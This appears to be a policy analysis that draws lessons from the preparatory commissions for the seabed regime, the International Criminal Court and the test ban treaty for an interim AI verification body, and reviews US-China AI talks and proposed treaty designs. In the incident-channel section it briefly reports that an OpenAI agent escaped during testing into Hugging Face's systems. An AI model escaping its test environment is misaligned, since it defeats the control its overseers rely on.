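Some of the provisions that the United States later rejected grew out of American offers. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) describes how Secretary of State Henry Kissinger tried to break a deadlock in 1976. In return for guaranteed access for private companies, he offered to help finance the Enterprise and to agree on provisions for technology transfer. He also appears to have proposed a periodic conference to review the mining rules. The Reagan administration, which took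 office in 1981, objected to all three provisions as they then stood in the draft. It complained in particular that the review conference could bind the United States to amendments it had not accepted.

In 1982 the American delegation returned to the talks with 68 pages of amendments. The Group of 77 developing countries took two days to reject them as a basis for negotiation. Twelve other governments, led by Canada, then drafted a compromise. Nandan and colleagues think it would have met most of Reagan's criteria, but the head of the American delegation refused to consider it. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

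The United States had another grievance, over how the commission was funded and who could join. *United Nations Financing of the Law of the Sea Preparatory Commission* (Hynes, 1982) traces how these terms changed during the negotiations. Early drafts would have funded the commission with a United Nations loan, which the new Authority would repay. Negotiators later considered charging the regular United Nations budget, and some industrial states replied that governments that paid should also take part in decisions. They wanted membership to be open to any state that signed the conference's Final Act, which did not imply approval of the convention. The final resolution kept the charge on the United Nations budget but limited membership to states that accepted the convention. The 21 states that had voted against the convention or abstained paid more than 60 per cent of that budget, and the United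 States alone paid 25 per cent.

On 30 December 1982, President Reagan announced that the United States would withhold its share of the commission's costs (Reagan Library, 1982). He argued that the commission was legally separate from the United Nations, so UN membership could not oblige a country to pay for it. A partial estimate put the costs at a little over 1.2 million dollars, which would make the American share only about 300,000 dollars. A year later, the United States also refused to pay its share of 6.3 million dollars for the United Nations office on the law of the sea (Papers Past, *U.S. refusal*).

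Reagan gave a different reason for staying away from the meetings. He said the commission would write regulations for the mining system but had "no authority to change the damaging provisions" of the treaty. The United States could have attended and argued as an observer, but even as a full member with a vote, it could not have reopened the provisions it disliked. The commission's limited mandate therefore seems to have mattered more to Washington than the rules on membership or voting.

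### Eleven years of work without the United States

While the commission met, the United States and its allies built a rival licensing system. Between 1980 and 1985 the United States, West Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Italy passed laws that let them license their own companies to explore the seabed, and they agreed to respect one another's licences. The Soviet Union, China and the Group of 77 held that such licences were invalid under international law.

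The two systems came into conflict in 1985, after several American consortia received licences for areas that other investors were claiming through the commission. The commission declared any claim made outside it "wholly illegal" but could not enforce this. According to Nandan and colleagues, it then spent much of its time looking for a way for the two systems to coexist.

The United Nations secretariat tried to keep the commission's members from dividing further. It wrote the basic negotiating texts itself, so that delegations did not start from rival drafts with extreme positions, and steered them towards points of broad agreement. The commission produced draft rules for the Authority's organs and a draft mining code this way, but it did not take up the main dispute over the convention.

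Because the outlook for mining was poor, the commission planned a smaller secretariat for the Authority and decided that the Enterprise should not mine until it could do so commercially. Both steps partly addressed American complaints about cost, although no American delegate attended the commission.

### Why the seabed regime changed

By 1989, 42 states had ratified the convention, and all of them except Iceland were developing countries. Together they paid 4 per cent of the United Nations budget. The convention needed 60 ratifications to enter into force, and it was increasingly likely to do so with hardly any members able to finance the Authority or mine the seabed.

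In 1990 the United Nations Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks outside the commission. He invited about thirty governments, including the United States, West Germany and the United Kingdom, none of which had signed. James Baker, the American Secretary of State, replied that he would not join a broader discussion until he was confident that it would lead to "constructive market-oriented results". The talks ran for fifteen rounds, opened to all governments in 1992, and produced no official record. Their list of nine problems closely resembled the objections the Reagan administration had made in 1981.

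The result was the 1994 Agreement, which prevails over the convention wherever the two conflict. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) shows how the Agreement answered the American objections. The Agreement removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology. It guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's Council, which makes most of the important decisions, by reserving one for the country that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force. It also gave the largest contributors seats on a finance committee that decides by consensus, and created a voting system that let small groups of states with a special interest block decisions.

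American companies also did well. Consortia that had invested under American law could obtain terms no less favourable than those of investors registered with the commission. Their government's absence therefore did them little harm, and the commission's 1985 declaration had no lasting effect.

The US absence from the commission explains little of this change. Most other industrial states signed the convention and could take part in the commission as members, but did not ratify it. They received nearly all the same improvements. The pressure came from the refusal of almost every rich country to join the treaty, whether or not it attended the commission. That pressure was slow to produce results. The national mining laws had at first made the Group of 77 less willing to compromise, and seven years passed before the talks began.

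Several other things had changed by then. Private investment in seabed mining had almost stopped, and the Group of 77 had begun to accept that commercial mining was much further off than governments had expected in the 1970s. Its members were therefore giving up income that few of them still hoped to receive soon. The collapse of the Soviet bloc made market rules easier to accept. Oxman says the talks became more urgent in 1993, when governments realised that the convention would enter into force before the end of 1994.

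These changes came within a few years of one another, so nobody can measure their separate effects. Most plausibly, the industrial states' refusal to ratify forced the regime to change and determined what the changes were, while the poor prospects for mining made it easier for the other governments to agree. Nandan started the informal talks as a United Nations official and later chaired the group that drafted the Agreement, so his account may somewhat overstate the role of diplomacy.

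The United States signed the Agreement in 1994 but has never ratified it or joined the convention. It might not have needed to wait until 1994, because the compromise its delegation turned down in 1982 already covered the guaranteed seat, the transfer of technology and the review conference. The other governments gained the participation of the rest of the industrial world, including Germany and the United Kingdom, which both joined later.

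Governments could spend twelve years on the seabed dispute because hardly anybody was mining in the meantime, but AI companies would keep building models during a similar dispute. The seabed negotiators also had to improvise, because the general law of treaties has no rules for amending a treaty that is not yet in force. An interim AI body that could at least propose changes to the agreement would give a dissatisfied key state a reason to attend.

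### Helping to draft for a court

The United States was one of seven governments that voted against the Statute of the International Criminal Court at the Rome conference in 1998, while 120 voted for it, according to IPS's *US Opposition May Cripple ICC* (1999). China also opposed it. Seven months later, an American delegation brought detailed proposals to the first session of the court's preparatory commission.

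The proposals concerned the Elements of Crimes, which sets out what a prosecutor has to prove for each offence. The United States had good reason to care about this text because American troops were stationed around the world, and precise definitions would leave prosecutors and judges less room to treat a disputed military decision as a crime. Some human rights activists told IPS that the American definitions were so narrow that the court could never work properly. They also feared that the delegation's continued opposition would slow the commission.

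Pfirter, a Swiss delegate who negotiated with the Americans in Rome and in the commission, writes in *The Position of Switzerland with Respect to the ICC Statute* that their exchanges were "not free from heated arguments". But relations were workable, and the commission finished the Elements and the court's rules of procedure on time in June 2000, after five sessions.

It is hard to tell how much of the final wording was American, because several governments submitted drafts and the commission kept no summary records of its debates. The United States made a more visible gain in the rules of procedure. Article 98 of the Statute stops the court from demanding a suspect if handing that person over would make the country holding them break certain international agreements. The United States pressed for a rule that would strengthen this protection. Before the June session, Human Rights Watch attacked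 a proposed rule on Article 98 as an attempt to "unravel the Statute's key provisions". It also attacked proposed wording that would have restricted what counts as a crime against humanity.

The commission adopted a version of the rule anyway. Under Rule 195 the court may not proceed with a request for surrender without the consent of the state that sent the person abroad, if an international agreement requires that consent. After 2002 the United States used this rule by persuading many governments to sign agreements not to hand over Americans.

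David Scheffer led the American delegation until January 2001. In March 1999 he said that priority for national courts had been an important American aim at Rome (Scheffer, 1999). Under that principle, the international court steps in only when a country is unwilling or unable to deal with a case itself. The United States had therefore protected some of its interests before the commission met, and it used the commission to protect more.

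President Clinton signed the Statute on 31 December 2000, the last day for signing, six months after the commission had finished the two texts. The Bush administration then "formally renounced" American obligations under the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Criminal Court*. It did so in May 2002, a few weeks after the sixtieth ratification had ensured that the court would be established on 1 July.

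Many of the other governments had probably hoped that the United States would ratify, but it did not. They got criminal definitions that a sceptical military power had examined line by line, and texts that the commission could adopt by consensus. In return they accepted some narrower wording and the rule on surrender. This looks like a fair exchange for them, though human rights groups would disagree about the rule. The parties could later amend both texts, and the United States could not delay the court, because any sixty ratifications were enough to establish it.

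The membership rule clearly mattered in this case. If the commission had admitted only signatories, the United States could not have taken part as a member in any of the five sessions that produced the two texts, unless it had signed much earlier. That seems unlikely, given how late Clinton left the decision.

### What the United States supports in the test ban commission

The United States was the first country to sign the test ban treaty, on 24 September 1996. China was the second, as the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) notes. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and no president since has submitted it to another vote.

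In August 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed ratification, decided to keep helping the commission with the monitoring stations and their data, but to stop paying for on-site inspection work and stop sending experts to it. The United States remained a full member throughout.

The division makes sense if the administration wanted only what it could use immediately. Seismic and radionuclide data help American agencies watch for foreign tests whether or not the treaty is in force. But nobody can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, so the inspection programme was preparing for something the administration did not want.

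American experts returned to the inspection work under the Obama administration, which favoured ratification. By 2011 Sweeney, whose reports describe the commission's inspection workshops, was attending them as a scientist from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. It is hard to know how much faster the work would have gone if the Americans had stayed, but the United States has more experience of nuclear testing than any other country, and the commission could not easily have found that experience elsewhere.

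American support for the monitoring system has continued under presidents of both parties. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025) records in-kind American contributions to detecting radioactive gases. The United States has also donated software for analysing seismic and sound signals, which the commission is using as the basis for its next system. The latest version of the analysts' interface arrived in January 2025, and experts from 25 national data centres were testing it later that year.

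The American government is developing this software for its own data centre, so sharing it probably costs little. Sharing it also gives the United States technical influence that does not depend on paying its dues on time or having a vote. Other members can accept that influence more easily when their own specialists test the software. An AI body would need the same kind of testing if it used American tools to check Chinese computing centres, or Chinese tools to check American ones, because each side would suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the software.

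### China's monitoring stations

The treaty assigns eleven monitoring stations and one laboratory to China. CTBTO's *Country Profiles* lists where each of them stands.

| Type of facility | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Infrasound | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Radionuclide station | 3 | 0 | 0 |
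| Radionuclide laboratory | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The commission certified the first Chinese station, in Lanzhou, on 16 December 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty. Four more followed within a year. Lassina Zerbo, then the commission's head, called this "excellent work" (CTBTO, 2017). The commission certified no more Chinese stations until 2025, when it certified the infrasound station at Kunming (IS16).

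Certification was only part of the delay. China had built several of its stations long before their data began to reach Vienna regularly, in about 2014. The reasons are uncertain, but China may have seen no obligation to send data under a treaty that was not in force, and it may have been reluctant to share information on its own seismic activity while the United States had not ratified. Technical problems alone are a less convincing explanation, since five stations were certified within twelve months once certification was under way.

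China still keeps some control over the flow of data. The seismic stations at Hailar and Lanzhou send their signals to the national data centre in Beijing, which relays them to Vienna through its own network. Eight signatories run such networks. China has also not signed a facility agreement, the contract that gives the commission tax exemptions and legal immunities in a host country, though 50 of the 89 host countries have.

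Progress seemed to speed up in 2025. Besides certifying IS16, the commission sent technicians to maintain two of the Chinese radionuclide stations, according to CTBTO. Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025) reports that China began the certification process for two of its auxiliary seismic stations in October. China hosts four of the network's seven auxiliary stations that are installed but not certified, so the commission has a lot to gain if this continues.

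The Chinese government presents all this as loyalty to the treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) described a meeting on 24 October between its head of arms control, Sun Xiaobo, and Robert Floyd, who runs the commission's secretariat. In the ministry's account, Sun supported the treaty's purposes and promised to help "steadily advance" the preparations, and Floyd praised China's work on its stations and its moratorium on testing. Floyd had reason to be polite, because the secretariat cannot finish the network without Chinese permission.

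The commission in Vienna could not have made China move faster by voting, and probably no one proposed a vote. It offered attention and praise, and kept working with Chinese institutes until the government was ready. The first certificate took two decades. An AI body might not have that long, so it should not assume that a country will open its facilities just because it has a seat.

### Accusations of secret tests

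A dispute over nuclear testing has strained the commission since late 2025. On 30 October President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to resume testing nuclear weapons immediately because other countries were already doing so. He did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions, which are the only tests the treaty forbids, or other tests such as missile flights.

Floyd responded the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025), saying that the monitoring system "can and will detect" any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet. It had detected all six declared tests of this century.

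When the commission's plenary opened eleven days later, the American delegation accused Russia of carrying out tests and offered no proof, according to Russia's envoy. This is Russia's version, reported by its state news agency, TASS. The same session still agreed on the two-year budget, so delegations seem to have kept the dispute separate from the budget.

By February 2026 American officials were claiming that China had hidden a nuclear test in 2020. One of them, DiNanno, told a meeting in Geneva that China was preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". The article *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* reports that the monitoring network registered two small tremors near Lop Nur, China's old test site. Floyd said that those data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

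He explained that the network can tell a nuclear explosion from other events only above a yield of about 500 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was roughly thirty times as powerful. Floyd's statement in October had sounded more confident than that limit allows, since a test of a few hundred tons could show up as a tremor without anyone being able to prove what it was. Any secretariat that has to defend its budget will be tempted to overstate what its system can detect, so an AI body's staff should publish the smallest violation they could reliably identify before anyone accuses a member of a violation.

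An inspection team might have settled the matter by looking for radioactive gas in the ground. CAPSS points out that until the treaty is in force, governments can only compare such an accusation with the monitoring data. The article also quotes a satellite-image analyst who thinks two recently dug shafts at the site are most likely for tests with a nuclear yield. The shafts would be evidence of preparation at most, and they do not show what happened in 2020.

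Not ratifying has therefore left the United States with no way to send inspectors to confirm its charge, and China with no recognised procedure for clearing its name if the charge is false. A voluntary visit might help, but a government that invited inspectors after one accusation would find it harder to refuse them after the next.

China delivered a statement at a September 2025 conference on bringing the test-ban treaty into force. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) does not list the United States among the speakers. But a speech takes little commitment, and China has brought the treaty no closer to entry into force than the United States has.

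### How much the rules mattered

Put side by side, the two states' choices look like this.

| Commission and state | What it accepted | What it refused | What it paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed, United States | Informal talks outside the commission from 1990 | Signing the 1982 convention and attending the commission | Withheld its share |
| Criminal court, United States | Drafting work from 1999, signature in 2000 | Ratification, and from 2002 any obligation from its signature | No separate contribution |
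| Test ban, United States | Signature, stations, shared data and software | Ratification, and for some years all inspection work | Its assessed share in most years, sometimes late, plus equipment and software |
| Test ban, China | Signature and, slowly, stations and data | Ratification and so far a facility agreement | Its assessed share, nearly a year late in 2025 |

The voting rule seems to have had little effect on how the two countries acted. Both joined the test ban commission although two thirds of its members could outvote them. They had other protection, because the treaty could not enter into force without their ratifications and no majority could send staff onto their territory. This does not show that either would accept a two-thirds vote on AI inspections, but it does suggest that they do not always need a formal veto to take part, provided that they have the important protections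 by other means.

Membership rules mattered more, at least for the criminal court. A more generous rule for the seabed commission would probably not have brought the United States in, because Reagan objected to things the commission could not change. He also objected to paying for it. Drafters can easily avoid that dispute by not charging governments for a body in which they have no vote.

American elections explain more of the United States' conduct than either kind of rule does. In 1981 a new president rejected a seabed text that his predecessors had spent years negotiating. In 2001 another new president stopped American work on inspections, and a year later he abandoned the court. American experts returned to the inspection work after another change of president. An interim AI body that lasts more than four years should expect at least one such reversal. It could prepare by first finishing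 the work that most needs American staff, and by keeping its own copies of the tools and data they provide. China has not changed course so abruptly, although its slow pace has deprived the test ban network of many years of data.

These are only three commissions, and the United States appears in all of them while China's conduct is well documented in just one. They are also hard cases. In the chemical weapons commission, which could also vote by two thirds, both countries took part and then ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force. The convention was about to take effect without them, and states outside it would have had no vote at its first conference and no claim to inspectors' jobs. The criminal court was also going to start without the United States, but that did not change the Bush administration's mind. The difference was probably whether the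 government of the day wanted the treaty at all.

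## AI bodies proposed or founded so far, and who is in them

As of early December 2026, no known treaty provides for international checks on AI, so an interim AI verification body would have no signed text to prepare for. The United States and China have started a dialogue and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Twenty-nine states, including China but not the United States, have founded an organisation for cooperation on AI. Bodies to verify an agreement that includes both countries exist only in published proposals.

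### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments had not held direct talks on AI safety for two years. The newsletter aisafetychina reports in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that China's foreign ministry then announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important results of the visit.

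China and the United States held the first round of their AI dialogue in the United States in September, as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng co-chaired it, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reports. A few days later, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments formally announced the dialogue and added a channel for reporting incidents.

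The American and Chinese accounts of that announcement, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Each describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel between the two governments for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

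The United States and China also use different names for the technology. The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", a term that most researchers reserve for systems far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry's own text still refers to AI. The difference is harmless in a press statement, but in an agreement with inspections, the definition would help decide which computers and models inspectors could ask about.

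The table sets out what each side said about AI after the three meetings between Trump and Xi so far in 2026.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks to follow on "AI protocols" | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents |
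| Shenzhen, November | Humans to be involved in any major military action | Closer coordination on safety risks; AI always to stay under human control |

The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. United Daily News reports that the two governments had confirmed the date and had been working out the agenda and participants, partly online. Neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place. It may have taken place without publicity or been postponed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

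Neither government has named verification as a topic. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The governments can discuss all of this without letting anyone verify what they say.

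Discussing testing could still help the two governments prepare for verification. Inspectors need an agreed method before they can measure anything, and governments that had compared their tests would at least know where they differed. Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments now have no rule that inspectors could verify compliance with, but they would have one if they agreed on such duties.

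### What the incident channel would do

Under the channel, either government should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments also have not published a threshold for what counts as serious.

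An alert channel depends on each side's willingness to report on itself, whereas a verification body has to find out whether a government's report is true and complete. The channel could still give the two countries some practice in describing AI failures to each other, and a record of accurate alerts would make later declarations easier to believe.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites a case from earlier in 2026 to argue for regular communication. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. The centre has a clear interest in presenting Chinese technology as part of the solution. But the case illustrates why a channel between governments may be slow, since company staff learn of such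 incidents first and a government can only pass on what the companies tell it.

### An understanding on military AI

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced the most specific commitment so far. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included this in a written statement after the talks.

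The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together more closely to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. It mentions no specific commitment on military decisions. The two governments may have reached the understanding that Bessent described, but anyone trying to hold China to it could cite only an American official's interview.

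TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They would also have to decide which actions count as major and how much a human must do. An officer who spends an hour on a decision and one who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds are both "involved", and an inspector examining the computers afterwards might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

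Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the idea but told VOA that the limits need to be clear, because commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. An interim body could usefully develop these scenarios, since the work requires little access to either side's secrets.

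In the same month as the understanding, the American delegation in Geneva opposed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, so the understanding does not mean that the United States now favours binding rules on military AI.

### An organisation with China and without the United States

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement. The signatories include China but not the United States.

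The organisation is therefore the closest thing to an existing intergovernmental AI institution that China has helped to found, but the United States, which has the strongest AI companies, is not a member. In its present form, it could not verify an agreement between the two countries under any voting rule, because it has no authority over American data centres. Other governments could use it to train specialists or agree on common standards. They might also come to see it as the default body for any later agreement, which would make American participation less likely.

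China seems to be keeping several forums open besides the new organisation, and it can favour whichever gives it the best terms. In September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called for the United Nations to be the main channel and described talks with Washington as an important path too. Xinhua's account of his answer does not mention the new organisation.

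### Designs that include both countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It has published two designs for an agreement, which distribute power quite differently.

MIRI's earlier draft treaty gives the work to a central agency. Its Executive Council can settle technical definitions by majority, but every party must accept an amendment. The United States or China could therefore veto an amendment but be outvoted on a definition, even though a definition can have much the same effect. For example, if the Council decided that a cheaper type of chip fell under the treaty, many more data centres might become subject to checks without any change to the treaty's main text.

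In November 2025 MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. Its members would track AI chips and verify their use. This version leaves more of the verification to the leading states and less to a central agency.

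The most likely reason is distrust. Each of the two governments would probably trust evidence gathered by its own specialists more than an agency's assurance, and would want as few outsiders as possible near its most sensitive sites. An agency with dozens of member states would have more people who could leak what they saw. The arrangement also lets the two countries begin without first building up a large international staff.

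This arrangement would leave other members with less knowledge of their own. If American and Chinese inspectors both reported no problems, a third government would have little independent means of telling whether they were right or had agreed to overlook something. It might still join, since it has little hope of stopping either power on its own, but it would have good reason to ask for access to the evidence.

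MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. Its design describes what might be sufficient if governments became much more worried than they are now, and is not a forecast of what they will accept.

In 2026, OpenAI proposed a different arrangement, an international body led by the United States that would include China. American leadership might make the body more acceptable in Washington, and it would probably suit an American company better than giving foreign governments equal power over its models. But China would have to admit inspectors from an institution led by its main rival. Guo said that relations with the United States should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and a permanently junior place seems unlikely to satisfy that.

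### Would Washington join?

President Trump has been more open to cooperation with China than to an international regulator. At a press conference on 20 November, he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards and described them as the only leading players, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He added, "Whoever wins SI wins." VOA reports that he has also declared that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

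An arrangement between two governments would fit these statements better than a commission open to every state, though it might not fit them well. Checks on AI would be of little use without some limit or duty to check, and Trump says he does not want rules that hold the technology back. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

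MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the two countries hold talks for a modest exchange of technical practices for now, instead of seeking a formal, arms-control-style agreement. The talks would cover shared dangers such as cyberattacks, misuse for weapons and unreliable systems, but not export controls or access to American models. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, a lesson they draw from the stalled Geneva talks of 2024.

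Their advice is practical in that two governments can compare safety tests without agreeing on who may buy which chips. But it would postpone verification indefinitely, and it may be hard to follow while the AI talks are part of the trade negotiations. Export controls are one of the main disputes in those negotiations, and the two officials who chair the AI talks are also responsible for trade.

Other American politicians want far stricter rules. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party gained ground in that month's elections, but she does not speak for the whole party. A treaty would also need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

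### Would Beijing join?

Chinese officials speak more favorably of international governance than American officials do, but they have not said that they would admit inspectors. When Xi called for AI to stay under human control, he did not commit China to any particular check, and Guo expressed support for the United Nations without specifying what he would want it to do.

Some Chinese scholars doubt that the United States is offering an equal arrangement. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage. American statements support that reading. An agreement that froze AI training at its present scale would also preserve much of the American lead, so China would probably ask for something in return.

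China's position on nuclear talks suggests how it might argue about limits on AI. Global Times says three-way negotiations with the United States and Russia would be neither fair nor realistic, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. A government that thinks it is behind in AI could likewise argue for waiting until it has caught up. The comparison is imperfect, since China is much closer to the United States in AI than in warheads and may have more to gain from an early limit.

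A dispute over chips is already testing the relationship. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The leaders still met on friendly terms, but the trade truce expires in January, and a breakdown could end the AI dialogue too.

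The restrictions may also make later verification harder. Bessent said China had ordered few of the American chips it can still buy under licence because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. As Chinese companies switch to domestic chips, American sales records will be a less complete guide to China's computing power, so a verification body would need more access to Chinese factories.

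Even if both governments firmly decided to join, each would still have a staffing problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security. A delegation to an interim body would therefore have to draw on several agencies that may disagree. The people who understood an inspection method might lack the power to approve it, and the officials who could approve it might first see it when their delegation asked for instructions.

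## Choosing the rules for an interim AI verification body

The founders of an interim AI verification body would have to decide who joins at the start, what outsiders may do, which decisions need consensus, where the money comes from, and who may adopt technical procedures before the members agree on final ones. Each decision affects the others. A two-thirds rule protects a government far better in a body of 18 than in one of 187. Nobody has run a body of this kind, so any advice on its rules is an inference from older treaties, some of which are better guides than others.

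### Who joins at the start

The smallest option is a body with only the United States and China as members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's design for a coalition, at first gives only these two countries seats on its Executive Council. The council decides by consensus. It can invite other governments to join a debate and see sensitive information, but they get no vote.

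A body whose only members are the United States and China hardly needs a voting rule, because any majority must include both. If a third country joined, a two-thirds rule would let either of them outvote the other with the new member's support. If the two countries start alone, they should therefore agree on the voting rule for a larger body before either has a candidate for membership in mind.

Two governments could start quickly, but other countries would then have to open their data centres under rules they had no part in writing. If several refused, that would show that the council was too small. It would also be a bad sign if urgent technical changes repeatedly lapsed because Washington and Beijing could not agree to keep them.

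A small group, like the 18 states that prepared the IAEA, could include the countries that make chips and those that host the largest data centres, and still meet often. The group would be failing if much of the world's new computing capacity appeared in countries outside it, or if the United States and China settled every question beforehand and the others only approved the result.

Admitting all signatories spreads the costs most widely and leaves fewer countries outside the body for companies to move to. The body's founders should worry if meetings fall short of a quorum or most delegations arrive without a specialist.

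The small group seems best for the first years. The founding text could name the United States and China as members and set a fixed test for admitting others, such as a minimum amount of computing capacity. Only the IAEA's experience directly supports this approach, but its founders had already agreed on a statute.

Drafters will also want to stop a government from keeping its seat for decades without ratifying. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which rewrote the seabed rules, offers one method. It let governments that had not yet ratified be provisional members of the seabed Authority, with the same rights and duties as other members, but they lost their place if they did not pay their contributions. Provisional membership could not last beyond 16 November 1998, and for the last two years the Council had to accept that the government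 was trying in good faith to ratify.

A deadline like that would work badly for an AI body. If the test ban commission had allowed only four years, it would have expelled both the United States and China in 2000. Linking membership to payment is more useful, but expelling a key state over a debt would also hurt the body more than the debtor. A milder penalty would be to suspend a late payer's special voting rights and its right to nominate candidates for senior posts until it paid.

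### Outsiders with large data centres

Some countries with large data centres will stay outside the treaty. The test ban commission lets a non-signatory attend if it is due to host monitoring stations, and an AI body could admit countries that host data centres in the same way. But a host can attend under this rule whether or not it cooperates.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, can reward countries that comply without joining. Its parties must ban trade in these substances with countries that have not joined. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) allows an exception if a meeting of the parties finds that such a country fully complies with the limits and has submitted the data to show it.

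A non-member that declared its AI chips and admitted visitors could get some of the benefits of membership, such as joint test results or easier access to members' chips. An interim body could offer the test results itself, but it could not promise easier access to chips, because national governments set export rules and no treaty would yet oblige them to change those rules.

Taiwan needs separate treatment because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is the leading manufacturer of AI chips. A rule that admitted "non-signatory states" would start a quarrel with Beijing over whether Taiwan is a state. Scher and colleagues point to a way around this in Taiwan's nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI secretariat could sign a similar side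 agreement without giving Taiwan a seat. China would still have to tolerate it, and chips matter more to the rivalry between Washington and Beijing than Taiwan's reactors do.

The body should probably let an outside host attend and speak on the methods that inspectors would use on its territory, provided the host admits at least one trial within a set time. A host that came to every technical meeting but never allowed a trial would be using its access to shape rules it did not mean to follow. The body should also be suspicious if a host's declared capacity stayed flat while its chip imports kept rising.

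### Which decisions need consensus

Drafters can sort decisions according to how much harm a wrong one could do and whose cooperation it needs. One possible division is this.

| Decision | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agendas, dates, election of officers | Simple majority | A bad choice does little harm |
| Staff, contracts, laboratories in willing countries | Two thirds | The secretariat can act without the losing side |
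| Methods for use inside members' data centres | Two thirds, with neither key state voting no | The work needs their access and touches their secrets |
| Changes to the founding text | Consensus | Governments joined on these terms |

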